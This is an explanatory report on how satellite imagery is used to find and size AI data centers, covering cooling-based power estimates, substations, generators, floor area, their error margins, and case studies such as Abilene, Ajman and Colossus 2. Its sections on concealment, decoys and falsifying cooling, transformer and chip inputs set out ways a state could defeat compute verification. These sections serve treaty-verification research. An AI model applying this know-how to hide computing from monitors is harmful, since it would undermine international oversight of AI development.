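# Camouflage, decoys and deceptive building design against imagery analysis of data centers

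## What a data center looks like from above and how a builder can mislead

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Commercial satellite images are detailed enough for analysts to count the fans on the cooling equipment, and they use these counts to estimate how much computing a site can hold. A builder who wanted to hide that figure could cover the equipment, disguise the building as something else, or install fake equipment to distort the count.

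Interest in such deception comes mostly from proposals for international agreements to limit AI development, which would need a way to find computing sites that states have not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sources of proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance for this purpose. The problem also exists without a treaty. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that deterrence between rivals depends on being able to locate the other side's computing. They think a state is more likely to evade an agreement with an underground site, or one disguised as ordinary industry, than with a data center on the seabed.

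Camouflage on a finished building can hide it only from overhead sensors. Chip sales records, inspectors, informants or satellite images taken during construction could still reveal it.

### The parts of a site

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, is a convenient example because nobody tried to hide it. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers, lists eight main halls, rows of cooling units, two substations and a group of ten gas turbines.

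The halls are the least informative part. They are very large and usually have flat, pale roofs that reflect sunlight, but the same is true of many warehouses. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, a building is probably a warehouse if only trucks and loading areas are visible around its edges. Even a correct guess about what a building was built for can mislead, because it may have been converted since. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) put its first Colossus data center in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*, filled it with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days.

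Cooling equipment is much more useful to an analyst. AI chips sit close together to exchange data quickly, and one rack of them, a little over two meters tall, can use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that operators instead run liquid through metal plates on the chips, pass the heat to water, and then expel it outdoors, normally through large machines in the open air.

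Many data centers use air-cooled chillers, box-shaped refrigeration units that release heat into the air through rows of small fans. The ones at Abilene have 24 fans each. Other sites use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, usually under a few large fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, a worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across.

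Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a regular row along the side of a hall. From above they look like narrow pale rectangles, and analysts can tell them from chillers by their lack of fans. The substation, which lowers grid voltage for the site, varies in appearance by country. In the United States it is typically an open gray slab holding transformers, steel frames and cables. In China builders often enclose it in a rectangular building, leaving only the cables visible. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors to keep the equipment cool.

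Some sites also generate their own power with gas turbines, which are bigger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. Using permit documents, the energy-data firm Cleanview puts the initial capacity of Abilene's turbines at 360 megawatts (MW). Turbines in the open are easy to count. In April 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus showed 35, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15 at the site. But turbines can be on a different plot from the computers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the turbines for xAI's second Memphis site are just across the state border in Mississippi.

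Epoch AI treats the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation at one site as the mark of a modern AI data center. Each is also found elsewhere, since cold stores have cooling units, hospitals have generators and steelworks have substations. But it is unusual for one building to need heavy cooling, a large grid connection and enough backup power to keep running when the grid fails. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and calls these patterns guidelines, because designs vary by company and country and a substation next to a hall may serve an unrelated neighbor.

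### Megawatts and chips

Analysts usually give the size of a data center in megawatts. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion and other overheads. A site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its facility power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Each hall at Abilene has about 103 MW of IT power and, by Epoch AI's preferred estimate, 147 MW of facility power, for a peak PUE of about 1.4.

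The unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 2,000 trillion 8-bit arithmetic operations per second. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 10 MW of IT power, and therefore about 12 to 15 MW of facility power. By that rule, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about as large as a single hall at Abilene.

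Power is only a rough guide to a data center's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites, Abilene needs about 8 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs nearly 13. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia needs about 21, because its chips do less computing per watt. Satellite images can help estimate a site's power, but converting that power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips are inside. A mistake about the chips can double or halve the answer even when the power estimate is right.

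These figures also describe capacity, and average consumption at the sites in the database is typically 60 to 80 percent of it.

### What the sensors record

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a more detailed picture. The free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which can show cleared land and new roofs. The best commercial pictures have pixels of 30 centimeters or less. One of the Omaha fans would span about 18 pixels in a 30-centimeter picture but only about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 picture, so counting fans requires the more expensive commercial pictures.

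Optical imagery records reflected sunlight at visible and near-infrared wavelengths and looks much like an ordinary photograph taken from above. It needs daylight and a clear sky. It shows only the outside of a building, so it cannot reveal racks, chips or indoor chillers.

Thermal infrared imaging records the heat that surfaces radiate, so it also works at night, but its pixels are much larger than those of visible-light images. The World Meteorological Organization's *Instrument* entry for the thermal sensor on the American Landsat satellites lists a resolution of 100 meters, which is coarse enough to blur a row of chillers into the roof beside it. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

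Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, so it works in darkness and through cloud. It combines echoes from successive points along the satellite's path to imitate a very long antenna. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite using 5-centimeter waves would otherwise need an antenna about 4,250 meters long to reach 10-meter resolution. Buildings tend to show up strongly because the pulse bounces twice before returning, for instance off the ground and then off a wall.

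Multispectral imaging splits light into several wavelength bands, usually 3 to 10 according to NASA's *Resolution*, and hyperspectral imaging splits it into hundreds. Materials that look alike to the eye can reflect differently in particular bands, which helps an analyst tell real vegetation from green paint.

### The analyst's tasks

An analyst with these tools has to find a site, recognize what it is, measure its capacity, and tell whether it is running. Each task requires different evidence, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

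Images alone are least useful for finding data centers. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can pick out even very large ones without already knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings are too generic. Consistent with that view, Epoch AI usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or a permit. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Epoch's analysts then searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on the buildings there.

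They recognized those buildings by comparing them with an Amazon data center in Indiana that they had already identified. The task is harder without a known design for comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling may be the key to the latter. At Horinger, cooling did help distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* classes two of the campus's three zones as AI sites because they have the cooling capacity that AI work needs, and excludes the north zone, which lacks it. However, the work there had begun with an official ceremony, so it tested whether cooling could help sort buildings at a known campus, not whether it could help find a data center in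 a landscape.

Analysts measure capacity by multiplying the number of cooling units by the heat each can remove, then correcting for overheads. Of their tasks, this one depends most on fine resolution and a clear view of the equipment.

A data center can look finished from above before it is running. In March 2026, two more halls at Abilene looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the halls already in use. Epoch AI estimated that they began operating in late May, partly because Oracle, which owns the chips, had posted in April that 200 MW was operational. That is about the capacity of the first two halls alone. Images of Horinger showed more direct signs of operation. Turning fans left colored smears because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and on one date water vapor hung above some of the towers.

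Heat is another clue. SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and presented it as showing activity in the cooling systems and substations. SatVu was describing its own product, which it sells, but the idea is sound enough because equipment under load is warmer than idle equipment.

### The builder's moves

A builder can counter these tasks by concealing or disguising the data center, putting up decoys, or distorting the measurement. Armies have long combined such methods, a practice the Soviet and Russian military calls maskirovka.

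Concealment keeps an object or its signature from view. A builder can put a roof over the chillers or build the whole site underground. The heat still has to escape, so a cover that blocks an optical camera's view may be much less effective against a thermal camera.

Disguise lets analysts see the object but makes it look like something else. Analysts rule out warehouses by checking for loading docks and trucks, so a builder could disguise a data hall by adding both. Some things that would help disguise a data center already exist for innocent reasons, such as indoor substations and the Memphis appliance factory. An analyst cannot treat a covered substation as suspicious in a country where most builders cover them.

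A decoy is a false object meant to be mistaken for a real one, such as an empty hall with dummy chillers beside it. It is meant to use up analysts' time and, under a treaty, perhaps inspections too, rather than to hide anything. It has to pass more than one test, since a thermal image may expose a dummy that looks right in a photograph but never warms up.

Distorting the measurement is the subtlest of these methods because it can work even at a known site. The builder leaves the building recognizable but makes the number of cooling units a poor guide to the power used inside, for instance by moving some units indoors or adding others that never run. A state that had declared a site might prefer this to hiding one.

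A building design can hinder one kind of imagery analysis without preventing others. Amazon's standard data center building, though not meant to deceive anyone, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI places the design outside the scope of its cooling model. The buildings in Madison County are of this general kind, and analysts still found them, recognized them, and judged five of them operational from their finished roofs and installed generators. But they could not use the cooling model to estimate the site's power. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists the cooling type as unknown and bases its estimate of 284 MW of IT power on imagery, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reporting.

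A secretive state would not publish filings, and there might be no newspaper story to start the search, so the same building there would probably be harder to find as well as harder to measure. But Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips get denser and the power used in each building rises.

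## Estimating power from cooling units, substations and floor area

Nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as the equipment produces it. The capacity of the cooling units therefore limits a site's IT power. Substations, backup generators and floor area also limit it, but more loosely. Analysts use these measures to check a cooling estimate, or to replace it where no fans are visible from above, such as at Amazon's standard buildings.

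### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's calculation begins with the type of cooling unit, because a cooling tower usually removes far more heat per fan than an air-cooled chiller. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fan diameter and the floor space each unit takes up.

To turn these measurements into a capacity, Epoch AI gathered manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them. A regression here is a formula for the typical capacity of a product with given features. The one for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate one. Once the analyst has a capacity for one unit, two more steps give the power of the building:

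IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat that doesn't come from the computers. Power supplies and lighting also warm the building, and part of the cooling capacity removes their heat. Total cooling capacity is between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

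Analysts usually assume a value for peak PUE. Unless it has evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI uses 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. It based these values on published averages and allowed for the extra power that cooling takes on hot days. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its own sites in 2025. Some analysts quote a higher industry average of about 1.6, but according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, that number comes from a survey that largely leaves out hyperscalers. For the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, the combined facility power is 1.3 times the combined IT power.

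Using a PUE of 1.4 when the correct value is 1.2 raises the estimate of facility power by about a sixth but doesn't change the estimate of IT power, so it is one of the smaller errors in the method.

### The towers at Omaha

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From that, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

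A permit document allowed a check. It puts the nominal capacity of the towers at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion is then:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is within 1 percent of the cooling capacity derived from the permit, but both are nominal capacities. The permit states a flow of water, and the convention for converting that flow to capacity assumes that the water cools by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit on each pass. The heat that the towers actually remove depends on the weather and the temperature of the incoming water.

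It also doesn't extend to IT power, where the figures disagree. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each finished building at 79 MW of IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would point to at least 175 MW, more than twice as much. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference in that entry, which also draws on regulatory filings and chip data. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest days. The same gap seems to exist at Google's Council Bluffs (East) site in Iowa. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives 237 MW for three buildings there, again 79 MW each, and the newest also has seven towers.

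The model's estimate of the towers' capacity was almost exactly right, but an analyst who put it into the next formula without adjusting it would have gotten more than double the published IT power.

### How large the errors are

Product specifications alone give only a rough estimate of a cooling unit's capacity. According to Epoch AI, the actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point the owner chooses. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite image shows how many fans there are but not how fast they are set to turn.

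Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. It has obtained a ground-truth cooling capacity in two cases, and its predictions were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it could only compare the cooling model's result with a second estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the result was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. Epoch AI also calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

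These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations, and models tend to fit the cases they were tuned on better than new ones. Two ground-truth cases are also far too few to show how often large errors occur. And somebody had disclosed or filed useful information about the reference sites, which an analyst could not expect in a secretive country.

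Power estimates based on cooling equipment alone can be imprecise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, range from roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence of accuracy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the margins as surprisingly narrow when images are combined with permits and hardware specifications.

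Misidentifying the type of cooling unit can cause a much larger error in a power estimate than miscounting the units. When Epoch AI studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the equipment for cooling towers and applied the tower formula, which gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW). It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water and so remove much less heat for the same fan area. For comparison, Epoch AI expects the Fairwater campus to reach about 2.3 GW of IT power when it is complete in 2028.

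Microsoft had not tried to mislead anyone. Epoch AI noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the confusion had inflated the estimate by only 50%, the result would have looked plausible and might well have gone uncorrected.

### From megawatts to computing capacity

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Epoch AI can then work out the power without looking at the cooling equipment:

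IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. Epoch AI sets this overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying a reference design for one of Nvidia's large servers. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but can use it less often because companies seldom publish the numbers it requires.

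Usually the analyst has to go in the other direction and infer the chips from the power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Computing performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = computing performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)

Chip power is the rated power of the AI chip alone, and the server overhead scales it up to the whole server. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses 1.74 as the product of the two overheads. The last number is the peak 8-bit performance of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists double that, on the assumption that the chip can skip part of the arithmetic, and Epoch AI halves it because most AI training doesn't skip that part.

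Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and holds chips rated at 1,000 watts. With a combined overhead factor of 1.74, it could power about 57,500 of them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. At that performance, the building's capacity would be about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

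If nobody has disclosed which chips a building contains, Epoch AI generally infers the type from who owns the building and when it opened. It estimates what each company had bought by then and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. The opening date greatly affects the estimate. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists 79 MW of IT power for each of the first three buildings, but 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, which opened about two years after the first. An analyst who measured the cooling perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chip could misjudge a building's computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

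Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records an error of this kind in the estimates for Huawei's site at Wuhu, China. In a November 2026 revision, the estimated power fell from 199 to 197 MW, while the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the change came from Epoch AI's switch from assuming only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to assuming a mix of four types.

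Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, a far wider spread than Epoch AI gives for power, which is a factor of 1.4 either way. So a treaty limit written in megawatts would be easier to check from overhead imagery than one written in computing capacity.

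### Substations

Most data centers get their power through a substation, and its transformers limit how much it can deliver. An analyst can estimate that limit from the number and size of the transformers or, more crudely, by comparing the substation's total area with that of a substation of known capacity.

The Federation of American Scientists demonstrated the comparison on Colossus 1, which has three substations. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. Later images showed a third, about as large as the second, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This fits well with the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and would get another 150 MW from a substation under construction,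 for a total of 300 MW.

This example illustrates the method well, but it is a weak test because the utility had announced the 150 MW well before the Federation published its report, and the inference depended on having a substation next door with a known capacity. The 142 MW may also be a share of an agreed supply rather than the limit of the equipment, since adding the old substation's 8 MW gives exactly 150 MW, the amount xAI was receiving at the time. The Federation concludes that exact estimates may not be feasible this way.

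Counting transformers can overstate a site's power, because operators install more of them than they need. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) sets out a standard design for planners at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In this design, a site with 100 MW of IT power needs about 150 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformer capacity. The MVA is the usual unit for transformers, and one MVA carries at most one megawatt of useful power. Three 50 MVA transformers would be enough, but the design adds a fourth as a spare, so an analyst who counted them all would get 200 MVA for 100 MW of computing.

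Transformer ratings can be more misleading at larger sites. For 500 MW of IT power, Challa and colleagues specify four 250 MVA transformers and twenty 50 MVA transformers. The power passes through both sets in turn as its voltage is reduced, so an analyst who added all the ratings together would count it twice and get 2,000 MVA, four times the IT power.

A substation also shows only how much power the grid can deliver. Colossus 1 had dozens of gas turbines in addition to its grid connection, and a site that generates all its own power might have a small substation or none. Unlike in the cooling method, an error in peak PUE affects the estimate of IT power here, because the analyst has to calculate it by dividing facility power by peak PUE.

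### Backup generators

A conventional data center has enough diesel generators to keep everything running when its main supply fails. *Speed-to-Power* designs follow this rule: in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power AI sites in the United States, the generators can carry the full facility demand even with one out of service. If an operator has followed that practice, the estimate is simple:

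Facility power ≈ (number of generators − 1) × capacity per generator

An analyst can count the generators in an image but usually gets their capacity from paperwork, because American operators need an air quality permit for diesel engines, and the permit lists both the count and the capacity. Without the permit, the analyst has to guess each generator's rating from the size of its housing. Challa and colleagues allow one generator for each 2.5 MW of IT power, so their 100 MW site has 40.

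The method doesn't depend on how the building is cooled, so it would work on an Amazon building with no visible fans. But it assumes that data centers have enough backup capacity to cover their peak power. According to Epoch AI, backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

Power estimates for the Goodnight campus in Texas differ widely depending on which equipment is counted. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* gives figures from a January 2026 permit application, which includes 173 backup generators of 3 MW each, or 519 MW in total, and gas turbines rated at 933 MW. The plans also include ten diesel generators for restarting the turbines after a shutdown, which an analyst could easily add to the backup total by mistake. Counting the backup generators suggests a site of a little over 500 MW, while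 counting the turbines suggests more than 900 MW. The turbine figure may be too high, since a site designed to run without the grid needs spare turbines for maintenance.

### Floor area

The oldest and crudest way to estimate power is to multiply a building's area by a typical power density, in watts per square meter. This doesn't require fine resolution or a clear view of the equipment, so analysts can measure the area on free satellite images.

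Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 American sites and calculated an average power density of about 1,625 watts per square meter, counting all facility power and all floor space. The middle half of the sites range from 1,110 to 2,140 watts per square meter, so two ordinary data centers of equal floor area can easily differ in power by a factor of two.

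The study used satellite and aerial images to confirm that each building looked like a data center and to match it with a mapped outline, but not to measure power. The power capacities came from Baxtel, a commercial data provider, which had them for 397 of the 403 sites. For the other six, Guidi and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict capacity from floor area, climate and the regional grid. Leaving those six out changes the study's total electricity consumption by only about 1 percent, so the total is a poor test of how well floor area predicts power.

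Guidi and colleagues tested the model by hiding some of the known capacities, predicting them and comparing the results. On one random split of the data, the model accounted for 81 percent of the variation between sites, with an average error of 8 MW. Over repeated random splits, the figures were 49 percent and 10 MW. When they withheld all the sites in one type of climate, the figures were 28 percent and 13.5 MW. The average site in the sample has a capacity of 40 MW, so these average errors are between a fifth and a third of that. Guidi and colleagues regard the model as a practical way to fill a few gaps and don't recommend it as a general predictor.

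Power is even harder to estimate for sites built for AI. The table applies the average density to three of them. The floor areas for the first two come from Epoch AI, which took them from a blueprint and an engineering firm. The details of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates come from its developer, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Building | Area (square meters) | Power at 1,625 watts per square meter | Estimated or announced power |
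|---|---|---|---|
| One hall at Stargate Abilene | 45,000 | 73 MW | 147 MW |
| Main building of Colossus 1 | 73,000 | 119 MW | 300 MW |
| Ajman | 100,000 | 163 MW | 100 MW |

The method estimates half the actual power at Abilene and well under half at Colossus, because AI racks use much more power than ordinary ones. It overestimates power at Ajman, although the announced footprint there may include more than the halls. Assuming a higher power density for AI sites wouldn't solve the problem, since the densities at these three range from 1,000 to about 4,100 watts per square meter.

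Cottier and Bye describe nearly identical three-story buildings in all three zones of the Horinger campus. One building in the north zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the one next to it has no cooling equipment that they could identify. The four buildings they count as AI sites in the other zones have dense rows of cooling equipment and average about 72 MW of IT power. An estimate based only on floor area would give all of these buildings about the same power.

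A picture from directly overhead shows the roof but not the number of floors, which the analyst has to work out from shadows or from a picture taken at an angle. The area of the whole site is a worse guide than the area of the buildings, because the share of land that buildings cover varies between sites. By Epoch AI's measurements, the halls cover about 10 percent of the land at Abilene, while the main building at Colossus covers about 18 percent.

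Images taken during construction might narrow the range. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst could estimate the number of rack rows from the foundations before the roof goes on. That estimate would be closer to a count than an assumed density is, though the analyst would still have to guess the power of each rack.

### Six estimates for Abilene

Stargate Abilene is the best example of how these kinds of evidence combine. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's power capacity, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. Crusoe, the site's developer, reported both power and chip numbers in its 2024 impact report. The six estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

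The highest estimate is 37 percent above the lowest, which is good agreement for methods with such different weaknesses. Epoch AI still gained a lot from having several methods, because its chosen figure is near the bottom of the range and an analyst with only one source could have landed anywhere in it. The estimate has since been stable. In October 2026, Epoch AI lowered the projected combined IT power of all eight halls from 843 to 824 MW, or about 2 percent.

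An estimate based only on the site's visible turbines would have been much too low. The turbines have an initial capacity of 360 MW, but eight halls at 147 MW each need almost 1,180 MW.

The eight halls share a design, so an error in estimating one hall's power repeats in all of them. A difference of 51 MW per hall adds up to 408 MW across the campus, nearly three times the power of a single hall. Under an agreement that limited total computing, the uncertainty about this one well-documented site would be larger than the power draw of a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

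### Inputs that a builder could falsify

To distort a cooling-based estimate, a builder can add dummy or idle units more easily than remove working ones, because the chips still need cooling and the equipment that provides it would have to be hidden. Judging from Fairwater, changing how the units look may be more effective. To make a site look small, a builder would need efficient equipment that looks like a less efficient type.

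A builder could disguise a data center's power use without false equipment by changing the operating point of its cooling units. Epoch AI has to assume that owners run these units in a typical way, and its specifications leave room for a unit to remove up to twice the predicted heat. A builder who accepted higher running costs could therefore get more cooling out of an ordinary-looking row of chillers.

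A builder can change the number of visible transformers at a substation or put them indoors. If some power came by another route, such as from turbines on a neighboring plot, an estimate based on the substation would be too low even if all its transformers were visible. Backup generators are the easiest equipment to leave out, because the computers need them only when the main supply fails. Omitting them makes the site less reliable, but an operator that can tolerate interruptions can do so to deprive analysts of that evidence.

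Floor area is difficult to fake because a hall is visible from the day its foundations go in. The assumption about power density is much easier to exploit. Basement floors add space that the roof doesn't reveal, and a builder can put dense AI racks in a building whose size and style suggest ordinary servers.

Images of a building's exterior don't show which type of chip is inside. Epoch AI infers the type from estimated sales and the opening date, so a state that acquired chips secretly, or replaced old ones after the building opened, could increase its computing capacity without changing what the images show.

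Falsifying one input may not be enough, because analysts compare estimates made from different inputs. Epoch AI rejected its own estimate for Fairwater after comparing it with the size of the building. A careful builder would have to distort several inputs in the same direction, but not by much, since a distortion of less than about 40 percent is hard to tell from ordinary error. Permits, utility announcements and company reports can help resolve such doubts, as they did at Abilene, but a government hiding a site could withhold or falsify them.

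## What public trackers have found, missed and misread

Since 2024, several groups outside government have used satellite images to track data centers, and owners have disclosed enough to check some of the groups' conclusions. Epoch AI publishes its estimates and methods. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, sells its satellite-based forecasts to companies. SynMax and Cleanview track data centers with a focus on energy. Academic researchers have mostly used images to confirm sites already on a commercial list.

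Civic groups use overhead images to check whether companies are obeying their permits. Local campaigners arranged the flight whose photographs revealed the extra gas turbines at Colossus 1. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI began removing turbines after the public complained. Regulators approved 15 permanent ones in July 2025, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

These groups are less independent of one another than they may appear. Most trackers rely on the same news stories and permits, and the analyst who wrote the Federation's report had earlier helped annotate Epoch AI's satellite images.

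### How sites come to light

Epoch AI learns of most sites from text, including news, company announcements, other people's databases, social media posts and its own older list of computing clusters. Stargate Abilene was already on that list, and the data provider Aterio had reported the Goodnight campus in Texas. Epoch AI then uses images to help find the exact plot and follow the construction. If it can't find the site in the images, it uses AI tools to look for a document with a more precise address, such as a permit.

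Epoch AI's analysts relied more on images in Madison County, Mississippi, where they spotted Amazon's buildings themselves. The search was easy because The New York Times had narrowed it from the whole United States to about 1,900 square kilometers, and the analysts knew they were looking for Amazon's buildings and what those buildings look like. A state hiding a data center could withhold all three clues, although it would still have to clear the land.

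While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about. So analysts can recognize a data center that nobody has pointed out to them, at least where such buildings cluster. This discovery doesn't show how well they would do in a region with thousands of factories and no known data centers.

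### What the coverage figure counts

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent, across 86 sites, in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it was 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

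Epoch AI calculates its database's coverage by comparing the computing capacity at the listed sites with a world total based on chip sales. Both numbers are estimates, so the share of capacity outside the database could be anywhere from 21 to 70 percent.

Much of that remainder is outside the database because of Epoch AI's own rules, so it shouldn't be treated as hidden computing. With some exceptions, the database covers only sites that began operating in 2024 or later, so it omits many chips in older buildings. It also omits most sites that will have less than about 100 MW of IT power when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Epoch AI thinks these smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of computing.

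Other sites are missing because nobody has had time to study them. Coverage roughly tripled in 13 months as Epoch AI expanded its research and companies opened very large new sites. Owners did not suddenly become more open in that time, so most of the 85 percent missing in November 2025 was probably never concealed.

Even a coverage figure close to 100 percent would not rule out a hidden site. If a state made chips in secret, they would be missing from both the sales total and the list of sites, so the coverage figure would not change.

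### An early milestone at Ajman

The developer Khazna announced its Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates on October 15, 2024, and said that work had begun. The Federation of American Scientists checked this against a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before. The image confirmed that work had begun, showing the outline of the site and a dark line through it. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

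Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground in the east of the plot. The Federation's analyst concluded that nobody could have completed the steel in the 18 days between. Later images support this conclusion, showing that metal framing was still going up in August and part of the eastern foundation was still exposed.

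The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the schedule also slipped. Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April 2025 that the initial phase would be completed in December 2026. The original promise was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

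The images could settle this dispute because Khazna had already said where the data center was and what it would be. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units beside a power company's building. Without that announcement, an analyst would have had little reason to suspect that the site was for a data center.

### The missing cooling at Colossus 2

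Colossus 2 is a harder test because the disagreement was about power. xAI bought a warehouse of about 93,000 square meters in Memphis in March 2025. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on August 22 and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW.

The August picture of xAI's Memphis site showed no substation or turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues traced the power supply to Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border, where xAI had bought a former power plant and was building power lines to the data center. An analyst who looked only at the Memphis site might have concluded that it had no power.

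By January 2026, xAI was promoting Colossus 2 as the first AI data center to use 1 GW, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that satellite imagery suggested only 350 MW of cooling capacity. In a January 19 post quoted in 3DTested's reprint of the article, Epoch AI wrote that the site could not cool 550,000 of these chips at full power "even in winter conditions". Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

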